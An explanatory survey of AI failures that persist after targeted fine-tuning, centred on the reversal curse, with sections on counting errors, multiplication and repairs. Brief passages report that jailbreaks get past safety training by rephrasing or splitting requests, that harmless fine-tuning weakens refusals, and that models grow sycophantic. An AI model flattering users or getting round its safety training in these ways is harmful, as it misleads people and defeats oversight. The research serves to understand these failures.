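# AI failures that persist after targeted data and fine-tuning

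## What it means for a failure to persist

When an AI model makes a known kind of mistake, its developers usually add training examples aimed at it. This often works, but some failures remain or come back in a different form. For example, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, took an image generator that had learned to draw faces and trained it further on 5,050 pictures of hands, each with exactly five fingers. It still produced clear, well-formed hands with six fingers. The generator cannot have copied the sixth finger from those pictures, so the error has to come from how the model learns or from how it turns what it has learned into an image.

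### How models learn and what they predict

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to minimize or maximize a quantity called the training objective, which measures how good the network's output is on the training examples. The architecture stays fixed during training and consists of the layers, their connections and the way the network takes in its input.

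The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a series of stages. Pretraining exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Preference training moves the model towards answers that people, or a reward model that stands in for them, rate higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one form of preference training. Developers attempt most repairs after pretraining because repeating that stage is very expensive.

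An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a single token, −log p is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so training pushes probability towards whatever tends to follow in real text. To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it and predicts again.

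An image diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. In training, the network receives pictures with random noise added and predicts that noise. The training objective is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise, averaged over many pictures and noise levels. This objective has no term for the number of objects in a picture.

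A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. In a common design, one network converts the image into lists of numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the question to predict the answer token by token. Such a model has to count the objects in an existing image, whereas a diffusion model has to generate an image with the right number of objects.

### Data gaps and inductive biases

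No training set contains every input a model will receive. Coverage is the part of the space of possible inputs that the training data samples, and poor coverage is the most common explanation for a failure. A data gap is a failure that is caused by too few relevant examples in the training data and that shrinks towards zero when developers add more.

Targeted data can help a great deal when a failure comes from a gap in the training data. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained one model to search for questions and images on which a second, vision-language model disagreed with a panel of others. They then fine-tuned the second model on a mixture of its ordinary training data and the examples the search found. On a test of questions about diagrams, a model with 3 billion weights improved from 76.0 to 85.3, passing the 84.6 scored by a 28-billion-weight model from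 the same family. Part of the original error therefore came from a data gap, but the result doesn't show how much of the remaining error does too.

The other explanation is inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. Its sources include the learner's architecture and its optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Every learner must have some such preference. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of a learner who is told that the string "1, 2 → 3" is valid and has to guess what other strings are. The learner might guess "3, 4 → 5" if they think the numbers count upwards, or "3, 4 → 7" if they think the arrow means addition. Both rules fit the example, and more examples would settle the matter only if they included a case where the rules disagree.

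*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) follows the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in defining a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Without a bias, a learner could only repeat its examples. Nobody deliberately chose most of the bias in large neural networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses networks that fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, although many other perfect fits would do badly. A standard explanation is that the learning algorithm implicitly favors smooth functions or solutions with small weights.

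*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) shows how much inductive bias can matter when the data is held fixed. Levine and Weiss trained several diffusion models on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and varied small details of the network, including the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image so that each output can depend on a wider area. With two pooling layers, the faces came out badly distorted. With three, the model drew fairly realistic faces that matched no training picture, and with four, most of its output was copies of the training pictures. Levine and Weiss also point out that a diffusion model that met its objective perfectly on the training set would only ever reproduce that set. Anything new that a diffusion model draws, whether a convincing face or a sixth finger, is therefore partly due to inductive bias.

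### What a developer can change

A developer who wants to remove a failure can change four things: the data, the training objective, the architecture and the optimization, which is the procedure that finds the weights. The developer can change the amount, selection or form of the data, and can add a term to the objective or replace it with a different measure of success. The architecture can be given more layers, different connections or a finer way of taking in its input. In the optimization, the developer can change the size and number of steps, the order of the examples and the starting weights.

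Multiplication is an example of a failure that persists under one training method but not under others. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. Trained only on problems and answers, it got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. It learned the outermost digits quickly, but the error stopped falling on the middle digits, which depend on many pairs of digits and on the carries between them. When Bai and colleagues added a term to the training objective that made the network's internal activity track the running sum, it reached perfect accuracy. They also trained a network on examples that included the intermediate steps, then gradually removed those steps until only the problem and answer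 remained, and this network also got every product right.

The architecture could represent multiplication all along. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the optimization, which settled on weights that small adjustments could not improve. They fixed it once by changing the training objective and once by changing the form of the data. A fix does not have to target the cause of a failure to work. The successful fixes also did not hold everything else equal, because the running sum and the written steps both gave the network guidance that bare answers lack.

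Training data can also become part of a model's inductive bias, because pretraining turns data into the weights from which fine-tuning starts. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports an experiment on 430 models with four kinds of architecture. The architectures ordinarily differ in how they learn, but preparatory training that built a chosen bias into the starting weights reduced those differences and in some cases removed them. Inductive bias therefore depends on initial weights as well as architecture, and it can be changed without a redesign.

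### Four ways of surviving a fix

A failure may persist on the cases the developer trained on. The small transformer, for example, still got nearly all four-digit products wrong after training on them.

A failure may disappear on the cases used for fine-tuning and remain on new ones. Chat models refuse many harmful requests after safety training, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

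A failure may also change form. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for reducing sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement) often made models less likely to correct themselves when the user offered genuine evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared models and found that those that looked less sycophantic also tended to revise their answers less in response to other information.

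*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simplified classifier to show one way a repair can cause new errors. The classifier adds up evidence from a genuine feature of the object and from shortcuts, which are features such as the background that predict the right label in training but not in later use. Suppose, for illustration, that the genuine feature has weight 1, and that the background and a watermark have weight 2 each. If a picture's background misleads but its watermark points to the right label, the sum is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, and a positive sum gives a correct answer. The developer then adds edited pictures in which the watermark no longer predicts the label, and the classifier stops using it. The sum for the original picture drops to 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier now gets it wrong. The worst case, in which both shortcuts mislead, improves from −3 to −1. In Alavi's model, accuracy on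 the worst group of pictures never falls as the edits cover more shortcuts, although accuracy on particular groups can fall. Image-recognition networks in the same paper showed the predicted pattern on synthetic and real images.

Lastly, a failure may return after later training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes chat models whose refusals weaken sharply after fine-tuning on harmless data, sometimes on only about 100 examples. The later training can also be the developer's own. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that turned out to be sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI wrote that it believed this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

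Each of these outcomes calls for a different check. A test on the added examples catches only a failure that still occurs on those examples. A developer needs to test inputs unlike them to find a failure that survives on new cases, and needs to test related behaviour that the repair was supposed to leave unchanged to find one that has changed form. No one-time test can rule out a failure's return, because any later round of training may bring it back.

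### Degree and date

How persistent a failure looks depends on how success is counted. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test. The failure rates probably overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already failed.

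The date of a reported failure matters just as much, because AI models improve quickly. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, and that tests meant to stay useful for years now stop being useful within months. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. By November, a paper by Kelly and colleagues about models that miscount coffee mugs could cite formally verified progress, made with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

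A failure that researchers call fundamental one year may thus be rare the next, and anyone claiming that a failure persists has to specify the model, the fix and the measure. It is false that transformers cannot learn multiplication, but a two-layer transformer fine-tuned on bare four-digit products gets fewer than 1% of them right. That result is compatible with another that Bai and colleagues cite, in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights levelled off at 95%.

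### Five cases

Researchers have studied five persistent failures in particular detail. In the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" fails to give A when asked about B. Extra fingers are an example of what Fu and colleagues call counting hallucinations, which are generated images of good quality whose number of objects or parts never occurs in the training data. Miscounting is a similar failure in models that answer questions, which may give the wrong number of letters in a word or objects in a picture. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy to include deference to views a user implies as well as those the user states. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

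## Why a model that learns "A is B" does not learn "B is A"

Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" An autoregressive language model trained on the same sentence may learn to answer only the first question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023; published at ICLR 2024).

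"A is B" is shorthand, because the reverse of a fact often needs different words. The reverse of "Tom is the parent of John" is "John is the child of Tom", and "John is tall" has no useful reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task through pairs of relations. The model trains on a fact that links A to B by a relation such as "husband", and must then name A when given B and the inverse relation, "wife".

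### The 2023 experiments

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that could not have been in any model's training data, in either order. They used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random. In one pairing, Daphne Barrington became the director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 of these facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on the whole set and tested it with wordings that were not in the training set.

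After training on description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name. For name-first facts, the figures were 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in the other. The 50.0% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder for a long description than for a name.

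A model with zero accuracy may still have learned something, because training could have made the right name more likely without making it the most likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the same dataset. They tested 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. In 11 of the 12, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

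More data of the same kind did not help. After training on a larger set of 40,000 documents, with 100 paraphrases of each fact, the smallest GPT-3 still scored 0.0% in the reverse direction. Changing the learning rate or batch size made no difference, and neither did switching to Meta's Llama-1. Berglund and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with instructions about how to answer certain questions. Llama-1 models followed more than 80% of these instructions when the question came before the answer, and less than 7% when the answer came first.

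The same GPT-3 models reversed statements almost perfectly when the statements were in the prompt, and even the smallest model scored at least 96%. The failure therefore concerns facts a model has to retrieve from its weights, and does not show that the model is unable to reverse a statement.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. When they asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each of those parents, and it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts for only 33%. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the tests with invented people, because they did not know the order in which GPT-4's training text stated these facts. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to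 reveal information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without any such training were also better at naming parents than children.

### How newer models do

The gap is much smaller in recent models when the facts are real. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting only facts that a model could complete when given the passage leading up to them. Their direct questions ask for whatever the source text mentions second, and their reverse questions ask for what it mentions first. When answering immediately, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 got 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions right, but when it could write out its reasoning first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

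These results are not directly comparable with those for GPT-3, because a fact from Wikipedia may occur in many documents and in both orders, whereas the fact about Daphne Barrington occurred in only one. Berglund and colleagues expected large and varied training sets to mask the curse in this way. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the remaining failures to Zipf's law, under which a few things are mentioned very often and most are mentioned rarely. Even trillions of tokens will therefore contain many facts that appear in one order only.

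Models still fail to learn the reverse of a fact when researchers control the order in which it is stated, at least in small models. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on 100 invented married couples, always stating who the wife's husband was. The model learned these facts completely, but its accuracy stayed around zero when it was asked who the husband's wife was.

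### What the loss rewards

Suppose the training text contains "Alice's husband is Bob". One term in the training objective is −log p(Bob | Alice's husband is), which rewards predicting "Bob" after those words. The term for "Alice" only rewards predicting her name from the text before this sentence, because "Alice" is the first word. No term rewards predicting "Alice" from "Bob". Each training step adjusts the weights based on how small changes to them would affect the loss on this sentence, and that loss does not include p(Alice | Bob's wife is).

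Training on "A is B" could still raise the reverse probability, because the same weights produce both answers. Such spillover does occur with paraphrases, where training on some wordings of a fact improves answers to questions in other wordings. Whether it occurs with reversals depends on the model's inductive bias. Berglund and colleagues suggested that an update on "A is B" may put information about B into the model's internal representation of A, and that nothing makes it also put information about A into the representation of B.

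Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that training on "A is B" has a negligible effect on "B is A" in a simplified model. The model reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed vector, and the score of token y after token x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a square matrix of weights. In the simplest case, the vector for token i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the score of token j after token i is the entry Θᵢⱼ. A training step on the pair (i, j) raises that entry by η(1 − p), where η is the step size and p is the probability the model currently gives to j after i, and lowers the other entries in row i. The score of i after j is Θⱼᵢ, which is in row j, and the step does not change that row.

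The full theorem uses random vectors, which overlap slightly, so a little of each update does leak into the reverse direction. Zhu and colleagues showed that

(reverse loss now ÷ reverse loss at the start) ≥ (training loss now ÷ training loss at the start)^ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its initial value and the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of where it started. The training data in the theorem includes every other pair in both orders. The result therefore covers Berglund and colleagues' attempt to teach reversal by example, and in this model such examples do not help. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for transformers with one layer, under further assumptions, and saw the same pattern in experiments with deeper ones.

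### A worked example with two couples

Ma and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer, but asked which solution training eventually reaches. Suppose the two training facts are "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan". The simplified network takes a person and a relation as input. Each person and each relation has a column of scores, with one score for every possible answer. The network adds the two columns and answers with the name that has the highest total. Ma and colleagues represent "wife" as the exact negative of "husband", so the network does not have to learn that the two relations are opposites.

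Many sets of scores would answer both training questions correctly. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result about gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. In such a network, gradient descent tends towards the matrix of scores with the smallest nuclear norm among those in which every right answer scores higher than every wrong one by a set margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The preference for a small norm is an inductive bias, since the training facts don't require it.

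For two couples, the solution in the proof gives the following matrix, multiplied here by 12 to avoid fractions. The columns are inputs and the rows are possible answers.

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Adding the "Alice" and "husband" columns gives each person's score as Alice's husband. Bob scores 7 + 2 = 9 and everyone else scores −3. Bob's margin of 12 corresponds to the required margin of 1 before the multiplication. The same sum for Carol gives Dan.

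The scores for Bob's wife are the "Bob" column minus the "husband" column. Alice and Carol each score 0 + 2 = 2, while Bob and Dan each score −2. This narrows the answer to the two women, but the margin between the right one and the wrong one is zero. Ma and colleagues prove that this happens for two or more couples, provided the smallest solution is unique.

The tie occurs because the "Bob" and "Dan" columns contain only zeros. Neither man is ever an input during training, so those columns don't affect whether the matrix meets the training requirements. Replacing a column with zeros can never increase the nuclear norm, so the smallest solution has zeros there. The matrix could store the missing knowledge as a positive number in Alice's row of the "Bob" column, which would break the tie, but training on forward facts does not require one. Ma and colleagues trained the network on ten couples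 and found weights that matched the theory.

The theorem concerns a very simple network with fixed attention and single-token names, so it cannot show that large models fail for the same reason. It does show that the failure can occur even with enough forward examples and an architecture that can represent the answer. The same network answers reverse questions after a change to the training data that adds no reversed facts.

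### Is it a failure of recall?

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, argue that models do learn that A and B are the same, and that they fail to recall the link backwards. They fine-tuned six chat models on the invented people from the original experiments, then asked each question both openly and with four options. The results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights were typical:

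| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |

Scores on the open-ended questions are the percentage of the correct answer's words that the model produced. Guessing would get 25% on the multiple-choice questions. After name-first training, the model could almost never produce the name from the description, yet it picked the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. After description-first training, it did little better than guessing on multiple choice, even on facts it could state in response to open-ended questions.

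Lin and colleagues attribute this pattern to a bias towards starting from names. When they asked a fine-tuned Llama 2 model to write down the relevant fact before choosing an answer, the fact it wrote began with a name in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question. A model that learned its facts with the description first then struggles to recall the rest, because it has no practice in going from a name to a description.

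The same bias could also explain the multiple-choice success. The options include the name that the model could not produce. A model trained on name-first facts can recall the description that goes with each name and compare it with the question, which requires only the forward link. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and concluded that the models have the association in both directions. However, those models could also have worked forwards from the options.

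Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, show that a model can often identify a parent's child by working forwards, from each candidate child to the parent. They gave four open models, with 7 to 8 billion weights each, the names of 512 parents and 64 candidate children for each parent. When they chose the child whose name made the parent's name most probable, they found a true child 87.9% of the time. When they chose the child whose name was most probable after the parent's, correcting for how common each name is, they found one 73.4% of the time. The better direction switched for facts in which the parent was the notable person, as one would expect if text about a family usually starts from its most famous member.

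The 73.4% is still far above chance, so the models had some reverse knowledge of these real families, perhaps because their training text stated some of the facts in both orders. For the invented people, the likelihood test found no reverse knowledge. Difficulty with recall may well explain much of the remaining gap in frontier models, where writing out reasoning recovers many answers, but it poorly explains the original experiment, which found no evidence of a backward link to recall.

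### Is it a failure of binding?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, connect the curse to the old neuroscience question of how a brain or network combines scattered pieces of information into one concept. They first trained standard transformers on facts in which each person and relation had its own single learnable vector. The models saw facts about one group of people in both directions and facts about another group in only one. They did well on the missing directions, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

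Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, while keeping the facts and the type of network the same. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for every variant of the architecture they tried. This limits what can be concluded from Zhu and colleagues' theorem, in which examples of other reversed pairs do not help, because the theorem assumes fixed vectors and Wang and Sun's transformers could adjust theirs.

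They propose two reasons why names make such a difference. One is that a model can represent the same person inconsistently. It represents Bob in its lower layers when it reads "Bob", and in its upper layers when it is about to output "Bob". Training does not force these representations to match, so what the model learns about Bob as an answer may not be available when he is the subject of a question.

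The other is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. Suppose that the names of two people, a and b, activate a layer's units in patterns α and β. If a training step includes both, the representation of a changes by

−η(‖α‖²gₐ + (α·β)g_b),

where gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the loss for each person. If the names activate different units, α·β is zero and each representation changes independently. Similar names activate some of the same units, so part of the update meant for b also lands on a.

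Wang and Sun tested these ideas by building a model that predicts concepts instead of tokens, which forces the two representations of a person to match. The model could reverse facts, but the accuracy of deeper versions fell to near zero when 20 people shared each first name and surname, as expected if entanglement is a cause. Wang and Sun still call their explanation a conjecture. Their design also required knowing in advance where in the network each concept would appear, which nobody can specify for ordinary text.

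### Is it a property of the objective?

Another possible cause is next-token prediction itself. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks. On a reversed task from the original experiments, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. GLM can use the text on both sides of a blank, so the two models differ in how they read their input as well as in their training objective. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the failure to left-to-right order, based on a controlled study, and rules out the explanation that models do not understand that one relation is the inverse of another.

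The training objective has no built-in preference for "A is B" over "B is A". *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that next-token prediction gives the same loss on a body of text and on its mirror image, once the model is relabelled to match. A model trained on mirrored text would presumably learn to predict A from B but not B from A. The failure occurs because the objective rewards only predicting later words in a sentence from earlier ones, not the reverse.

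The objective cannot be the whole explanation, though. Wang and Sun's first models and Ma and colleagues' network both used next-token prediction, and both learned to reverse facts they had seen in one direction. The evidence fits a combination of causes better. The objective does not require a model to learn the reverse link, and the inductive bias of an ordinary language model does not lead it to learn the link anyway. Training on text that states a fact in both orders teaches the model that fact in both directions, but in the original experiments, 30 other facts stated in both orders did not teach the general rule.

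### Should a model be expected to reverse facts?

One objection is that there is nothing to explain, because each direction requires separate machinery. To complete "Alice's husband is", a network has to recognize Alice among all possible inputs and produce Bob among all possible outputs. To go the other way, it has to recognize Bob and produce Alice. Similarly, a telephone directory sorted by name doesn't help you find the owner of a number, and that isn't a failure of logic. Berglund and colleagues cite research that supports this view. Some of it suggests that transformers store facts as one-way links from a key to a value, and other studies found that editing a fact inside a model changes it in only one direction.

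Training a model to reverse every statement would also be a mistake. Zhu and colleagues point out that an objective that treated both directions alike would teach a model to turn "John is tall" into "tall is John".

The objection makes the result less surprising but does not remove the practical problem. Each of the invented descriptions was meant to fit only one person, so reversing those facts was valid. A good predictor of text might also be expected to reverse them, because people often state a fact in both orders, and seeing one order in training is evidence that the other will appear. A model that had learned this regularity would raise the probability of the reversed sentence at least a little, but GPT-3 did not.

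People have trouble with reversed order too. Most recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people recall sequences less well in reverse. A film fan might remember the name of Tom Cruise's mother when asked for it but not know who she is when given only her name. But the effect is weaker in people than in models. Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in which people who had learned something in one direction performed only at chance in the other.

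## What repairs the reversal curse and what the repairs change inside

A model can answer "Who is Bob's wife?" correctly in two ways. It may have stored the marriage once, in a form it can use from either end, or it may have stored "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" as separate facts. Either way, it passes a reversal test, but if the facts are stored separately, correcting one leaves the other unchanged. Researchers have reduced the reversal curse by changing the data, the training objective and the architecture, and some have also looked at how the repaired models store facts.

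### Adding reversed text

The most direct repair is to train the model on each fact in the other order too. Golovneva and colleagues did this automatically by training on both the original text and a reversed copy. Reversing the order of all the words also turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so they also tried two methods that keep some words in their original order. One uses a program to detect names and keeps each name intact. The other cuts the text into random chunks of up to k tokens and reverses only the order of the chunks.

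Keeping names intact was essential. In a test with invented code names, the training data included every pair forwards and half of the pairs backwards as well. Ordinary training scored 0% on the missing directions. Reversing whole words scored 95.8% when names had two words but only 2.0% when they had five. Reversing the text while keeping names intact scored 100% at every name length, as did reversing random chunks when k was at least the number of words in a name.

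The method also worked on invented celebrities. When a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights was fine-tuned on name-first facts, the method raised its accuracy at giving the name for a description from 0% to 99.0%. For description-first facts, accuracy at giving the description for a name rose from 4.0% to 70.0%. Gains on real people were smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion weights on forward and reversed text, and it named a parent's celebrity child in at least one of ten tries for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same computing power. Only 5% of the reversed text kept names intact, because detecting names takes a lot of computation.

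The model trained with random chunks did slightly worse on other abilities than an ordinary model trained with the same computing power, averaging 48.8 on nine standard benchmarks compared with 49.4. But it had seen only half as much distinct text, and it beat an ordinary model trained once on that half, which averaged 47.5.

Training on reversed text teaches a model only the predictions that text contains. In a test with 100,000 invented biographies, a model trained with name-preserving reversal, which reverses the text but keeps each name intact, gave a person's full name 99.0% of the time from all six biographical details, but almost never from the birth date alone. Each biography began with the name, so the name came after all the other details in the reversed copy, and the model learned to predict it from the whole combination.

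*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* shows the same dependence on order in models trained from scratch on generated text about families. The text stated relations between people in only one order but stated jobs in both, as in "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef". Accuracy on questions about people was much lower in the reverse order, while accuracy on questions about jobs was nearly equal in both. Jobs were also easier to learn than names because they came from a list of only 300.

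That study tests the order of names in a fact separately from the fact's meaning. After reading "A is the father of B", a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" with B, and accuracy on such questions peaked above 95%. The answer requires knowing that "son" reverses "father", but A still comes before B. Accuracy collapsed when the question started from B, and it collapsed just as much for relations such as "friend", where the reverse relation is the same word, so there is no inverse to learn.

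### Adding sentences that state no new fact

Training on reversed text supplies the missing direction one fact at a time. Ma and colleagues challenged the widespread view that the reversal curse is a fundamental limit of autoregressive models and that they therefore need reversed text. They instead added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. A one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts, which name each wife's husband, scores the possible wives equally when asked who a man's wife is. Adding the identity sentences breaks this tie, even though they do not reveal who is married to whom.

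This happens because gradient descent tends to find the score matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. The table illustrates this with a reduced version of the problem. For each combination of input and answer, it shows how much higher a true pair scores than a mismatched one.

| Answer | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 with forward facts only, 1 with the bridge | x |
| Bob | 1 | 0 with forward facts only, 1 with the bridge |

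The forward fact requires the 1 in the lower left. The identity sentences require the two values on the diagonal, because the network now has to pick Alice for "Alice" and Bob for "Bob". No training sentence constrains x, which the network needs to name Bob's wife.

The nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. With forward facts only, this gives

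√(1 + x² + 2|x|) = 1 + |x|,

which is smallest when x = 0. With the identity bridge, and x between 0 and 1, it gives

√(3 + x² + 2(1 − x)) = √(4 + (1 − x)²).

This value falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so the smallest solution contains the reverse link. At x = 1 the columns for Alice and Bob are identical, and one shared pattern gives a smaller value than two different ones. The example leaves out the column for the relation and the comparisons between men and women. Ma and colleagues prove the result for the full one-layer problem, provided the smallest solution is unique, and their trained network answered the reverse questions for all ten couples.

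However, a real language model, Llama with 1 billion weights, still did not learn the reverse when Ma and colleagues added simple sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the forward facts about their 100 invented couples. They had to reword the identity as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". They also stated the forward fact as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" and kept "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. To answer the test question, it has to apply the second fact to "Bob". Reverse accuracy rose from near zero to about 50%, though an earlier version of the paper reported 40%.

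The reworded sentence is true of any married woman called Alice, so it adds no information about this couple. But it brings training closer to the test, because it trains the model to answer a question about a wife with "Alice", which is never an answer when the model is trained on forward facts alone.

The repair is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but about 10% for three-token names. It also depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and, in networks of this kind, favours a small nuclear norm. Accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The best result required repeating each forward fact six times. Many of the remaining errors occurred because the identity sentences encourage the model to copy the name in the question, so it answers that Bob's wife is Bob. The experiment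 shows that a model can learn to reverse facts without reversed examples, but the method is far from practical.

### Training a model to fill in blanks

A masked language model learns by restoring words hidden from a text, and it can use the words on both sides of each gap. If "Alice" is hidden in "Alice's husband is Bob", the training objective rewards predicting "Alice" from "Bob", whereas next-token prediction never rewards predicting a word from those that follow it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested how much masked training helps and what it changes inside a model.

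The experiments used four benchmarks. Simple Reversal has 1,000 abstract entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. Nonsense Entities consists of comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fictional Celebrity uses the invented people from the original reversal experiments, and Semantic Structure is a hierarchy of made-up categories. Many facts appeared in both directions during training, but the test facts appeared only in the forward direction.

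Coda-Forno and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch for Simple Reversal. For the other benchmarks, they fine-tuned BERT-Large, a masked language model with 340 million weights, and Gemma 3, an autoregressive model with 4 billion. Masked fine-tuning can also train Gemma to fill in blanks. Each training example is a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence, which the model learns to predict token by token.

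Accuracy was near 0% on all four benchmarks with next-token training, and both forms of masking raised it above zero. The next table gives the scores for three of the benchmarks, and the results when Coda-Forno and colleagues never masked the source, the entity that comes first in the forward statement. This test is not well defined for Semantic Structure.

| Benchmark | Masked language model | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
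|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

BERT and Gemma also differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so the gap between 86.4% and 45.0% does not show that one objective is better than the other. The zeros are more informative because the models still saw the source in every sentence and were trained to fill in other words, but could not produce the source when asked about the other entity.

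The same happened in the forward direction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked language model on "A > B" and never hid B, it could not complete "A >" with B, because training on a word only as context does not teach a model to produce it.

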